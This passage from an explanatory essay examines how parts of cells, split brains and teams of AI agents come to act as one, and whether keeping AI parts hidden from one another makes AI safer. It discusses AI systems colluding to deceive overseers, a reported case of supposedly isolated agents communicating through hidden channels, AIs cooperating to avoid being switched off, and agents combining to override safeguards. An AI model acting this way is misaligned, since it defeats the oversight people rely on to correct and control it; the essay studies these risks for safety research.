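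In *Split brain* (2017), Yair Pinto and colleagues reported evidence of more unity than the classic experiments had found. Their two patients couldn't compare objects on opposite sides of the visual field, as expected. But they could identify and locate an object anywhere in the visual field, answering with either hand or in speech. The researchers concluded that the surgery divides perception but leaves one conscious agent. *Visual integration across fixation* (Pinto, Villa and colleagues, 2023) again describes conscious processes as unified and automatic ones as split.

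Volz and Gazzaniga (2018) think the hemispheres may have been cueing each other. For example, a hemisphere that knows the answer might move the head slightly, and the other could learn to read the movement. The hemispheres would then be communicating by a route outside the brain, which isn't evidence of a single agent. Pinto's team replied that the critics had no substantive evidence of cueing.

Tests on new patients have since supported the classic picture. Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, tested three people whose corpus callosum had been completely cut and one, BT, whose surgeons had left about a centimetre intact at the back. The table shows how many trials each patient got right when the task needed both hemispheres.

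| Task | BT (partial cut) | NR | TJ | LJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feel a touch on one hand and show the same spot on the other | 10 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 30 | 0 of 3 |
| Name an object held in the left hand | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 5 |
| Count fingers shown on the left | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 3 | Not available |

The three patients with complete cuts did well on tasks that needed only one hemisphere. TJ, for example, located all 26 touches when she could answer with the hand that was touched. But when asked to name an object in her left hand, she insisted that she felt nothing. She also failed to arrange coloured blocks into patterns with her right hand and blamed her eyesight, then quickly made most of the patterns with her left.

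Anatomists associate the surviving strip mainly with vision, so the researchers had predicted that BT would fail the touch and language tasks, but BT passed them all. Santander, Bekir and colleagues (2025), in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, found the same pattern in brain scans. Patients with a partial cut kept widespread links between the activity of the two hemispheres, even with only a centimetre intact, while complete cuts disrupted those links.

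Unity in a brain therefore seems to need far less bandwidth than a healthy brain has, though a centimetre of the corpus callosum still contains many fibres. It may also need time. BT took the tests about six years after surgery, and some earlier patients with a similar remnant still had problems in the first six months. Bekir and colleagues suggest that BT's brain reorganised itself around the surviving strip, and that a smaller strip might have been too small to allow this.

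The clearest effect of a complete cut is that the patient no longer has a single set of beliefs. The hemispheres still serve the same body, and patients usually get through the day without internal conflict, but *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* describes some who know what they want to wear while one hand reaches for something else. These patients tend to experience this as a hand they can't control rather than as a rival person. Some smaller connections between the hemispheres remain after surgery, so nobody has observed what two completely separate hemispheres would do.

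### AI teams that hold different facts

Teams of AI agents are easier to experiment on, because researchers can decide exactly what each agent knows. Psychologists have long used tasks called hidden profiles, in which a group can find the right answer only by combining facts that different members hold. *Consilience* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which human groups spent much more time on facts everyone already had than on facts only some members had, and did worse than groups whose members all had every fact. Groups of language models fail in many of the same ways. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) describes HiddenBench, a widely used test made up of 65 hidden-profile tasks.

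Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *TeamGym*, measured the loss with eight language models and more than 300 problems from law, finance, medicine and software. For each problem they identified a minimal set of facts that together determine the answer. In a tax problem, for instance, one such fact might be that an employer paid a worker $5,012. They then compared three arrangements:

1. One model receives all the facts and answers alone.
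2. Each agent receives one fact, and a coordinator questions the agents one at a time before answering.
3. The set-up is the same, but each agent has to find its fact in a longer document.

Splitting the facts lowered the success rate by 22.9 percentage points on average, and hiding them in documents lowered it by another 19.9. Since the agents all worked towards the same answer, these drops support premise 1, that hidden information keeps parts from acting as one. In a separate test on finance problems, where one agent held all but one of the facts, narrow questions from the coordinator added to the loss because they elicited only some of what that agent knew.

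More communication wasn't always better, though. In one set of tax problems, some agents had documents to read but no relevant facts. Teams solved 21.2% of these problems when the final decision-maker read everyone's messages, and 68.9% when the researchers deleted those agents' messages. Full reporting could hurt because these teams didn't make the best use of the reports, and it is always best only for teams that do.

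Park and colleagues also trained small models with a reward that depended only on the team's final answer. On finance problems for teams of four, the average score rose from 25.5% to 40.8%, and the share of problems on which every agent spoke rose from 62.5% to 82.5%. In another experiment, the coordinator learned to question every agent about contracts. It still did this on merger agreements, but its score there barely changed, from 5.1% to 5.6%. A team can evidently learn to coordinate without getting much better at its task. Neither result shows that sharing information gave the agents a common goal, because the reward had already given them one.

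### Passing on internal states instead of text

When a language model reads a text, it stores a set of numbers for each word or word fragment at each of its layers. It uses this store, called the key-value cache, to produce what comes next. The closest equivalent to a gap junction in AI teams is LatentMAS, the system described in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025). It places one agent's cache in front of the next agent's, so the second agent continues as if it had done the first agent's reading and thinking itself.

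Sharing caches can improve a team's performance. In *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026), teams built on a small model gave exactly the right answer to 22 of the 65 HiddenBench tasks when they passed on caches, and to 15 when they exchanged text. The teams that passed on caches transferred an average of 279 megabytes per task.

Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested whether the receiving agent uses the cache. They gave the sender four invented names, each paired with an invented word, and asked the receiver which name went with a given word. One model answered essentially every question correctly with the right cache, but only 23% to 25% with a cache of irrelevant pairings, about what it would get by guessing among the four names.

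The researchers then gave receivers caches from the wrong question, and about 64% of the time the receiver gave the answer that cache pointed to. In those cases it treated another agent's state as its own, as a cell does when calcium flows in from its neighbour.

The results changed when the receiver could solve the problem alone. On standard maths and science questions, the right cache beat a wrong one by less than the 2.8-percentage-point gain that LatentMAS's developers had reported. On a set of medical questions, blanking out the cache lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, but swapping it for another question's cache lowered it by only 0.4. Having a well-formed cache helped, but it hardly mattered which question the cache came from. A better score therefore doesn't show that two agents have pooled what they know. Cheng and colleagues also tested two other systems that pass on caches, and found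 that one transferred only part of the information and the other transferred none that they could detect.

### A memory that agents did not know they shared

*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes a move from teams whose agents kept separate memories, and often repeated one another's work, to teams that share a central store. Central stores have problems too, such as clutter and agents overwriting each other's entries.

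Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, tested what happens when agents aren't told that their memory is shared. Each run had four agents, two of which needed each other's results. In one run, one agent had to add up the digits of 659838 (39) and another the digits of 861298 (34). Both had to report the product, 1,326, but neither could see the other's number. The instructions described the memory as a place to save intermediate work and didn't mention other agents. Entries didn't show who wrote them.

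The researchers ran the experiment on two independently built systems. The table shows how many of 50 runs using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ended with both agents right.

| Store | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | 49 | 47 |
| Private to each agent | 0 | 0 |
| Shared, but without an instruction to check it again before answering | 1 | 0 |
| Shared, with the partner's number already in it | 50 | 50 |

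All the agents looked in the store at the start, when it was empty. They succeeded only if they looked again after their partner had written to it, and one ordinary sentence in the instructions determined whether they did. Other models failed for a different reason. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 rarely wrote its own result to the store, so its pairs almost never succeeded. When the researchers added the missing numbers, its pairs succeeded in 48 and 50 runs.

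This is strong evidence that shared state can make separate agents solve a problem as one agent would, but it doesn't show that they formed a common goal or even knew about each other. Abrahamsson and colleagues did not measure intent, and some apparent cooperation was accidental. In one run, two agents with unrelated problems saved their answers under the same name. One then read back the other's 77, noted that the saved value was wrong, and submitted its own answer of 52. In the pairs with linked tasks, both agents were looking for the same number only because the researchers had given them the same final question.

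Agents have also found hidden channels outside such experiments. As Abrahamsson and colleagues recount, the independent evaluator METR found in August 2026 that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated and acted together the month before.

### Measuring whether a team is more than its members

Success rates can't show how a team's members combine what they know. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) recommends dividing the information that parts carry about an outcome into three kinds: redundant information, which is available from any of several parts; unique information, which is available from only one; and synergistic information, which is available only from parts taken together. In the two-bit game, neither x nor y alone reveals anything about whether they match, but the two together determine the answer, so all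 the information is synergistic. If both parts saw the same bit, all their information would be redundant.

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) used these ideas to study groups of ten agents. Each agent proposes a number, and the ten numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate, don't know the size of the group, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They need to play different roles, because if all ten respond in the same way, they overshoot. When the total is 20 too low, for example, ten agents that each add 5 make it 30 too high.

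One of Riedl's tests compares two ways of predicting a group's next error. Let V be the group's total error, X₁ to X₁₀ the agents' individual guesses relative to an equal share of the target, and I(A; B) the information that A gives about B. The score is

I(V now; V next) − [I(X₁ now; V next) + … + I(X₁₀ now; V next)].

A positive score means the group's total predicts what happens next better than the individual guesses do when taken one at a time.

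Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three conditions. In the first, agents had only the rules of the game. In the second, they also had an invented personality. In the third, they had a personality and an instruction to think about what other agents might do. All three conditions showed synergy, but only the groups with the extra instruction developed stable, complementary roles directed at the target. These groups did not succeed significantly more often than the others. Across all the groups, neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but the combination did. Riedl suggests that redundancy keeps agents aimed at the same target, while synergy lets them contribute different things.

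These measures do not track coherence closely. The groups with only the rules scored well on synergy but coordinated poorly. Conversely, Riedl and Rosas point out that perfectly synchronised copies can provide only redundant information, yet they might pursue a single goal flawlessly. The researchers therefore distinguish integration as "oneness" from integration as cooperation. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) predicts that AI agents could form groups with their own motives, such as fully automated corporations, but leaves open how much synergy a group of identical models can achieve.

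The team experiments above gave the agents a fixed task with one right answer, so they could not show whether sharing information had combined different aims. The test that Jørgensen and colleagues applied to voting countries comes closer to showing this, because it changes what the members want and checks whether the group responds as one agent would.

### Whether sharing or common interests came first

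Fairly narrow channels were enough in all three kinds of system. Gap junctions carry only small molecules, BT's hemispheres needed about a centimetre of fibres, and GPT-6 Astra's agents needed one number each. When Park and colleagues raised the maximum message length from 32 to 128 tokens (words or word fragments), GPT-5.5's success rate on two sets of legal problems rose from 55.3% to 78.6%. Raising it to 256 brought no further gain.

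But in every case the parts had strong common interests before anyone measured the effect of sharing. Body cells come from one egg, the brain's hemispheres develop in one body, and designers gave the AI agents one team score or one shared answer. These cases are good evidence that sharing lets parts with a common goal act as one, which the reduction of a team to a single agent had already proved in theory. They are much weaker evidence that sharing produces the common goal.

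Cells are the best candidate for the stronger claim, because changing the voltage in a tadpole can change what its cells do without changing their genes. Both explanations may be right on different timescales. Over millions of years, shared genes would have made it safe for cells to open channels to their neighbours. Within one animal's life, those channels may keep the cells working for the body.

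Animals can share a blood supply and still lack a common interest, as sea squirts of the genus *Botryllus* show. They live in colonies with a shared blood supply, and neighbouring colonies can fuse. After fusion, stem cells from one colony sometimes take over the other's reproductive organs, so that the second colony spends its food raising the first one's offspring. Colonies fuse only if they have a matching version of a highly variable gene, which mostly limits them to close relatives. They would have little need to be so selective if a shared bloodstream were enough to give them a common goal.

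A similar experiment with AI agents would be simple to run. Abrahamsson and colleagues' two agents could keep their shared store, but each would score only when the other answered incorrectly. Each would then have a reason to leave the store empty or fill it with false numbers.

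## Whether safety can rely on parts staying hidden from one another

If sharing information helps parts act as one, keeping them in the dark might stop them. Some people hope this could make powerful AI safer. The hope is that if the parts of a system cannot see one another's knowledge, aims or conduct, the system will not pursue any single dangerous goal efficiently, even if some of its parts have such a goal. It combines three claims:

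1. Parts will stay hidden from one another as systems become more capable.
2. Parts that are hidden from one another will not act as one.
3. A system that does not act as one is less dangerous.

### Drexler's case for separate systems

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, gives this hope its best form. Drexler wants people to be able to use very capable AI systems that they don't trust, even for research on AI safety. Instead of consulting one system, they would consult many, some proposing answers and others looking for faults in them. The usual objection is that the systems would collude to deceive their users. Drexler replies that collusion depends on conditions that designers can choose. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, a later essay in which Drexler reprints the argument, contrasts two sets of conditions:

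| Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if |
|---|---|
| There are few systems | There are many |
| It works even when some refuse to join | It fails unless all of them join |
| The systems have similar histories and aims | They have different histories and opposing aims |
| Any system can communicate with any other | They have only a few narrow channels |
| They decide repeatedly and can observe the results | They decide once and can observe little |
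| They all know that these conditions hold | They don't share knowledge of their situation |

The first three conditions depend heavily on one another. Suppose 20 systems each have a 90% chance of joining a deception that fails if even one refuses. If they decide independently, all 20 join only about 12% of the time (0.9^20). If they are copies that always decide alike, all 20 join 90% of the time. If the deception needs only ten of them and they decide independently, at least ten will almost certainly join.

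The last three conditions are forms of internal opacity. They limit what the systems can tell one another, how much of one another's behavior they can see, and what they know about their shared situation. Drexler therefore relies on opacity only in combination with the number and diversity of the systems.

Drexler also argues that engineers would want most of these conditions anyway, because competing systems produce better answers, a fixed model that treats each problem separately gives more stable results, and each system needs only the information relevant to its task. This matters because developers will be tempted to drop a safety measure that makes their product worse.

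### Why capability may erode opacity

Preventing parts from sharing information often makes a product worse, as Park and colleagues found when they split the facts of a problem among several agents. Developers who choose the best-scoring design will therefore tend to choose one whose parts share more. Training can also increase sharing without anyone choosing it, since a reward for the team's final answer favours agents that pass on what the others need.

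A collective superintelligence consists of smaller intellects and is especially good at tasks that they can divide up and work on at the same time, according to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom argued that if the members became more and more tightly integrated, the collective might eventually become a single intellect. If so, a team of AI agents could turn into one agent through a series of upgrades, each intended only to improve the team's performance.

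Yudkowsky expects sufficiently capable systems to act as one by reasoning about one another's code, even if their designers try to prevent it. People can't reason about such code reliably, so they would be left out of any deals the systems made. In a discussion with Drexler, Yudkowsky argues that if 20 systems much smarter than people could all do better by cooperating, it is rash to assume that people can keep them from doing so. The systems might not need full access to one another. Each could consider the range of programs the others might be, and cooperate if it expected enough cooperation in return. The programs in Duclaux and colleagues' simulations followed a similar rule.

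Drexler replies that dismissing a promising approach requires something like a theorem, not general claims about smart entities. Drexler also thinks Yudkowsky wrongly assumes that a system with superhuman abilities must be an agent with a mind of its own. Yudkowsky doesn't expect a proof and accepts that people might be able to keep fairly weak systems from cooperating, but doubts that weak systems could protect the world from stronger ones that someone else builds soon after.

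One crux is whether the systems would have anything to gain from each other. They can gain by cooperating even if their aims have nothing in common. Suppose two AIs each want sole control of the same resources, and people will switch both off unless they cooperate. If they cooperate and then toss a coin for the resources, each has a 50% chance of getting what it wants instead of no chance.

The AIs have no reason to cooperate, however, if their aims are exact opposites, so that whatever is good for one is equally bad for the other. If winning the toss is worth 1 to each AI, then losing it is worth −1, and the toss is worth 0 on average, the same as being switched off. Yudkowsky thinks that building two AIs with exactly opposite aims would take far more control over what AIs want than developers have.

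Yudkowsky's argument is convincing about what very capable systems would have reason to do, but less convincing about whether they could do it. Programs that read each other perfectly can still fail to agree on how to divide the gains, and proving what another program will do can take too long. Still, designers can't assume their intended separation will hold, as OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents show.

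### Why some opacity may last

Even when parts share everything, each has limited time to read it. Suppose each of 1,000 agents writes 1,000 tokens at every step. To read everything the others wrote, an agent would have to read 999,000 tokens before taking its next step. If the others each sent a ten-token summary instead, it would read only 9,990 tokens, but it would miss whatever the summaries left out.

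Brains may face a similar limit. According to one hypothesis, people take time over unfamiliar decisions because separate memory networks have to take turns using a few pathways to the neurons that weigh the evidence.

Parts with limited bandwidth can't share everything, but they may still share enough to act together, since cells, brains and teams of AI agents have all managed with narrow channels. Parts could also trade in an internal prediction market, as in Ngo's design, where a single price reflects what many traders know.

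Checking reports also uses resources. Suppose 1% of a part's reports are false, and acting on a false report loses 100 units. Trusting a report then loses 1 unit on average, so a check is worthwhile only if it uses less than 1 unit. More capable parts can check reports with fewer resources, but they can also write reports that are harder to check.

Specialisation may also limit integration, because parts that do different jobs may think in different concepts. Ngo imagines an AI in which one part devises a clever, convoluted plan, and another part can't follow it in detail but has rules of thumb that suggest it will fail. An AI that forced both parts to use one set of concepts might lose this warning, just as political factions that merge usually neglect some of what each cared about.

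Ngo thinks a system can do without such warnings only if it plans well enough to take everything into account. The chess program Stockfish comes close to this within the game, where it calculates so many lines of play that it can safely break the usual principles. Ngo expects AI to become superintelligent well before it can plan that precisely in the real world.

A specialised part need not have aims of its own. A biologist can use a program that predicts protein shapes without knowing how the program works, and the program has no aims that conflict with the biologist's. Similarly, an AI could have one part that sets goals and many others that carry out narrow tasks. Those parts would know little about one another, yet the AI would pursue a single goal. Specialisation therefore gives us more reason to expect that an AI's parts will stay opaque to one another than that the AI will stay incoherent.

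Finally, some parts gain by hiding information. The sales staff would not have mentioned the cancelled order even if they had had a faster way to send messages. This kind of opacity may outlast the others, because better technology for sharing doesn't remove the motive to hide. It is also the worst kind to rely on for safety, since the parts with the most to hide may be the ones people most need to catch.

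### Whether capable models make scattered or systematic errors

Whatever happens to opacity, researchers can test whether AI models behave more coherently as they become more capable. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by consistently aiming at the wrong result or by doing something different each time. They usually had a model attempt the same task at least 30 times, and then split its error into two parts:

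error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely its answers scatter around their average. The researchers define error-incoherence as the variance divided by the error. It is 0 if a model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if its answers are scattered but right on average.

Suppose the right answer is 10, and a model answers 12 half the time and 16 the other half. Its average answer is 14, so its squared bias is 4² = 16. Each answer is 2 away from the average, so its variance is 2² = 4. Its error-incoherence is 4/20, or 20%. Suppose a better model answers 10 half the time and 12 the other half. Its squared bias and variance are both 1, so its error-incoherence is 50%. The better model's error is a tenth as large, but a larger share of it comes from variance.

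The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, programming problems, and questions about the models' attitudes to AI risk. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a version of the formula based on the probabilities a model gave to each answer.

On all these kinds of task, errors scattered more when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. To check that this wasn't just because hard questions take longer, the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Errors scattered more in the longer half than in the shorter half, although both were about equally accurate.

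On easy general-knowledge questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, however, the share of error due to scatter stayed the same or rose with size, though the trend was noisy.

The researchers also trained small models to copy an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models got larger, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. The researchers also included an older survey in which one group of people ranked animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to rank lower for coherence.

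Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM disputes this in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. Under the paper's measure, a superhuman system that made hardly any errors would count as highly incoherent if those errors were mostly random, while a broken model that gave the same answer to every question would count as highly coherent. One of the researchers agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise.

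RobertM also argues that in most of the experiments, coherence stayed the same or improved with size. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the study, replies that more intelligent systems were less coherent in two of the three main comparisons. But those two were the survey and the models that copied an optimiser. The third, which used ordinary language models, had mixed results, so it gives little support to the idea that larger models become less coherent, though it does suggest that size alone doesn't remove scatter.

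The finding about longer reasoning is stronger, but its cause is uncertain. In *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, a critic suggests that a long chain of reasoning can plausibly lead to more of the available answers than a short one. If so, the scatter may come from the questions and reveal little about the models. In *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, another critic argues that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

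An agent's errors can also vary between attempts while being consistent within each one. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) uses language models to classify every mistake in failed runs of AI agents on long tasks. In the first third of a run, 58% of the mistakes were new and the rest followed from earlier ones. In the last third, 39% were new. Agents rarely caught and corrected their first mistake. An agent that misunderstands its task at the start may therefore do the wrong thing consistently for hours, even if its next attempt would go wrong differently.

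### Whether capable models have consistent preferences

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for coherence in what language models choose. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked about each pair in both orders, in case a model favoured whichever option came first.

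They then looked for circular preferences like those of the diner who kept swapping pizzas. Three options make three pairs, so there are 2³ = 8 possible sets of choices. Two of these are circular, so a model that chose at random would produce a cycle 25% of the time. The largest models did so less than 1% of the time. A single utility function also predicted larger models' choices more accurately than smaller models' choices. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest estimated utility more than 60% of the time.

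Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had each of 20 models choose which of two questions to answer, or which of two work tasks to do, and then start on it. More capable models had fewer circular preferences between questions, with a correlation of −0.67 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship).

Some of the circular preferences came from models that tended to pick whichever option was in a certain position. Because the researchers shuffled the positions, these models' choices look almost random. When the researchers left out the six models with the strongest position habits, the correlation for questions weakened to −0.60. With a similar exclusion for work tasks, it was only −0.25, which could easily be due to chance. The results without those models are more informative about hidden parts, because a position habit is not a conflict between aims. Wang and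 colleagues prefer the results for all the models, since a model with a position habit is incoherent whatever the cause.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used a harder test. Because it's easy to fit a utility function to a fixed list of choices, they asked whether models' preferences also make sense when the options change slightly. They built 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of an outcome ordered from least to most desirable. A ladder might run from a treatment that slightly eases a disease to one that cures it. They compared every version with the same 30 unrelated outcomes. A coherent model should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one against the same alternative.

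Across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the ladder comparisons passed on average. Yet when models compared two versions from the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time. So a model might pick a cure over partial relief, but choose partial relief over some third outcome more often than it chose the cure over that same outcome. The test is strict, since one small dip anywhere in the seven steps counts as a failure. Most choices followed the general direction of the ladder.

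The table shows the pass rates of the six models that the researchers tested both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Size made no clear difference. GPT-5.4 did worse than its smaller Mini version, and even with reasoning it did slightly worse than Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model that scored 60.0%. Reasoning helped five of the six models. The models were not always least consistent on the same topics, but on average they did worst on personal freedom and religion and best on questions about life and species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models may be reproducing real disagreements in their training data.

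These studies are compatible. More capable models seem better at avoiding outright preference cycles, but their preferences aren't yet consistent enough to fit a single utility function.

### Which measurements bear on internal opacity

None of these studies changed what the parts of a system could learn about one another, so they can't show whether hiding parts from one another causes incoherence. Hägele and colleagues compared separate attempts by one model, and the other studies compared a model's choices with one another. A model with consistent preferences could contain many parts that are hidden from one another but trained to work together. A model might also be inconsistent because it is sensitive to how questions are worded, even if it has no parts with separate aims.

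A smaller experiment by Hägele and colleagues comes closest to testing sharing. They averaged o4-mini's answers over groups of up to 32 attempts. The variance was inversely proportional to group size, but the bias stayed the same. In the earlier example, averaging four answers from the first model would cut its variance from 4 to 1 and leave its squared bias at 16, so its error-incoherence would fall from 20% to about 6% (1/17).

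Pooling the attempts therefore removed the variation among them but left any mistake they shared. The researchers expect other ways of correcting errors to have a similar effect. But averaging works better for answers than for actions, because an AI acting in the world often can't undo one attempt and try again.

Sharing may also contribute to the benefit of reasoning. A model that reasons in writing makes its intermediate thoughts available to all its later steps, which might help it reconcile considerations it would otherwise handle separately. But reasoning also gives the model more computing time, and Ajayi and colleagues didn't try to separate the two effects. GLM-4.5 became less consistent when it reasoned, which neither explanation predicts.

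Experiments that vary access, such as those by Park and colleagues and by Duclaux and colleagues, are better evidence that opacity can hinder joint action. But Park and colleagues tested only teams with a common goal, and Duclaux and colleagues tested only simple programs in one game.

### Acting together without seeing one another

Parts that are hidden from one another can still form a coherent agent, as the actor-critic pair and groups that use VCG both show. Jørgensen and colleagues warn that, without anyone intending it, several simple AI systems might form a larger agent in this way, with abilities and goals that none of them has alone.

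Parts can also have similar aims without communicating, because developers trained them on similar data. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of different models became more alike as the models became more capable. Wang and colleagues found that any two models tended to rank types of question in much the same order, with a typical correlation of 0.79. The correlation was about 0.5 to 0.6 for work tasks.

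This makes it harder to get the diversity that Drexler's plan requires. If models from 20 different companies have learned similar preferences, they may behave more like 20 copies of one model than like 20 independent decision-makers. However, the evidence doesn't show that models share any dangerous aim. Most of the preferences that Wang and colleagues measured are harmless, such as preferring to explain a concept over recommending a product. Similar preferences can also make AIs rivals, as when each wants the same resources for itself.

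### Harm from parts that cannot see one another

Even when opacity makes a system less efficient, the loss may be too small to make the system safe. When the buyer and seller can't see each other's values, they lose only about 16% of their possible gains from trade. A system that pursued a dangerous goal 16% less efficiently would still be very dangerous.

A system can also be powerful without being well coordinated. A commenter on RobertM's critique distinguishes "relative coherence", which is how well a system coordinates its parts compared with how well it could, from "absolute coherence", which is how much it can bring together in total. Google probably coordinated its staff better when it had fewer than ten employees, but it can do far more now. Similarly, an AI with much more potential than people could waste a lot of it and still overpower them.

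Some harms don't require the parts to share a goal. In a blog post, the hot mess researchers imagined an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. Jørgensen and colleagues cite work on AI agents that compete for a shared resource and quickly exhaust it, although each acts rationally. They also cite work on agents whose abilities are harmless separately but could together override safeguards and carry out a cyberattack. A part that knows only its own small task may be unable to tell that it is contributing to harm.

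Hiding parts from one another also prevents good parts from checking bad ones. Suppose a company's sales staff invent orders to earn commission. The factory staff know which orders they have filled, and would report the fraud if they could see the sales records. Similarly, the part of an AI model that tracks harmlessness can stop a harmful answer only if it can detect what the rest of the model is about to do.

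Whether hiding parts from one another makes a system safer depends on how many parts it takes to do harm. Suppose a system has ten parts, each with an independent 5% chance of being willing to do something harmful. If the harm requires all ten, they are very unlikely to all be willing, and hiding them from one another helps keep it that way because they can't persuade one another. But if one part can do the harm alone, there is a 40% chance (1 − 0.95^10) that at least one is willing, and hiding the parts mainly keeps the others from noticing what it does.

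Drexler's plan limits most communication between parts but requires some, because a system that looks for faults in an answer has to see the answer. The plan therefore depends on designers controlling what information each part receives. It doesn't support the idea that a system is safe merely because its parts happen to have little information about one another.

### Keeping parts open to people

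A system's parts may be hidden from one another without being hidden from people, and the reverse is also possible. The table gives an example of each combination.

| | People can read the parts | People can't read the parts |
|---|---|---|
| **Parts can read one another** | Agents that write to a common log in plain English | Agents that pass on their key-value caches |
| **Parts can't read one another** | Agents with separate logs that only their developer can read | Agents that share nothing and keep no readable record |

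The danger of collusion is greatest when the parts can read one another but people can't read them. Engineers may move towards this arrangement for ordinary reasons, such as better performance. Separate agents with readable logs are safer in this respect, because their developer can look for warning signs across all of them and the agents have less information to coordinate with.

Ngo proposes a way to read the parts of a single AI model from outside. It has four steps:

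1. Develop a mathematical theory of how an intelligent agent arises from the interactions of its subagents, which could apply equally to subagents made of still smaller ones.
2. Search a neural network's parameters and internal activity for the patterns that the theory predicts. Other researchers have searched for a network's beliefs in a similar way, using patterns that probability theory predicts.
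3. Work out what behaviour goes with each subagent, and so build up a map of what motivates the AI.
4. Watch which subagents are active in order to detect lies and unusual behaviour.

Ngo hopes the map would become more accurate as researchers put more effort into it. For example, the most important subagents might explain 80% of the variation in an AI's choices, and the smaller subagents inside them might explain 80% of the rest. Together, the two levels would explain 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 96% of the variation, and a third level that explained 80% of the remainder would bring this to 99.2%.

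The remaining few percent could still matter a lot. Ngo accepts that small subagents might together produce behaviour that would surprise anyone watching only the large ones. Ngo thinks even an AI considerably smarter than people would find it hard to arrange this deliberately, but has not shown that it couldn't.

The proposal also assumes that neural networks contain subagents that a theory could describe neatly. One sceptic expects current networks to be too messy for this, even if Ngo finds the right theory. A supporter replies that if AI systems tend towards this structure as they become more powerful, traces of it should already be visible, and the method should work better on more capable systems. Ngo is still working on the first step.
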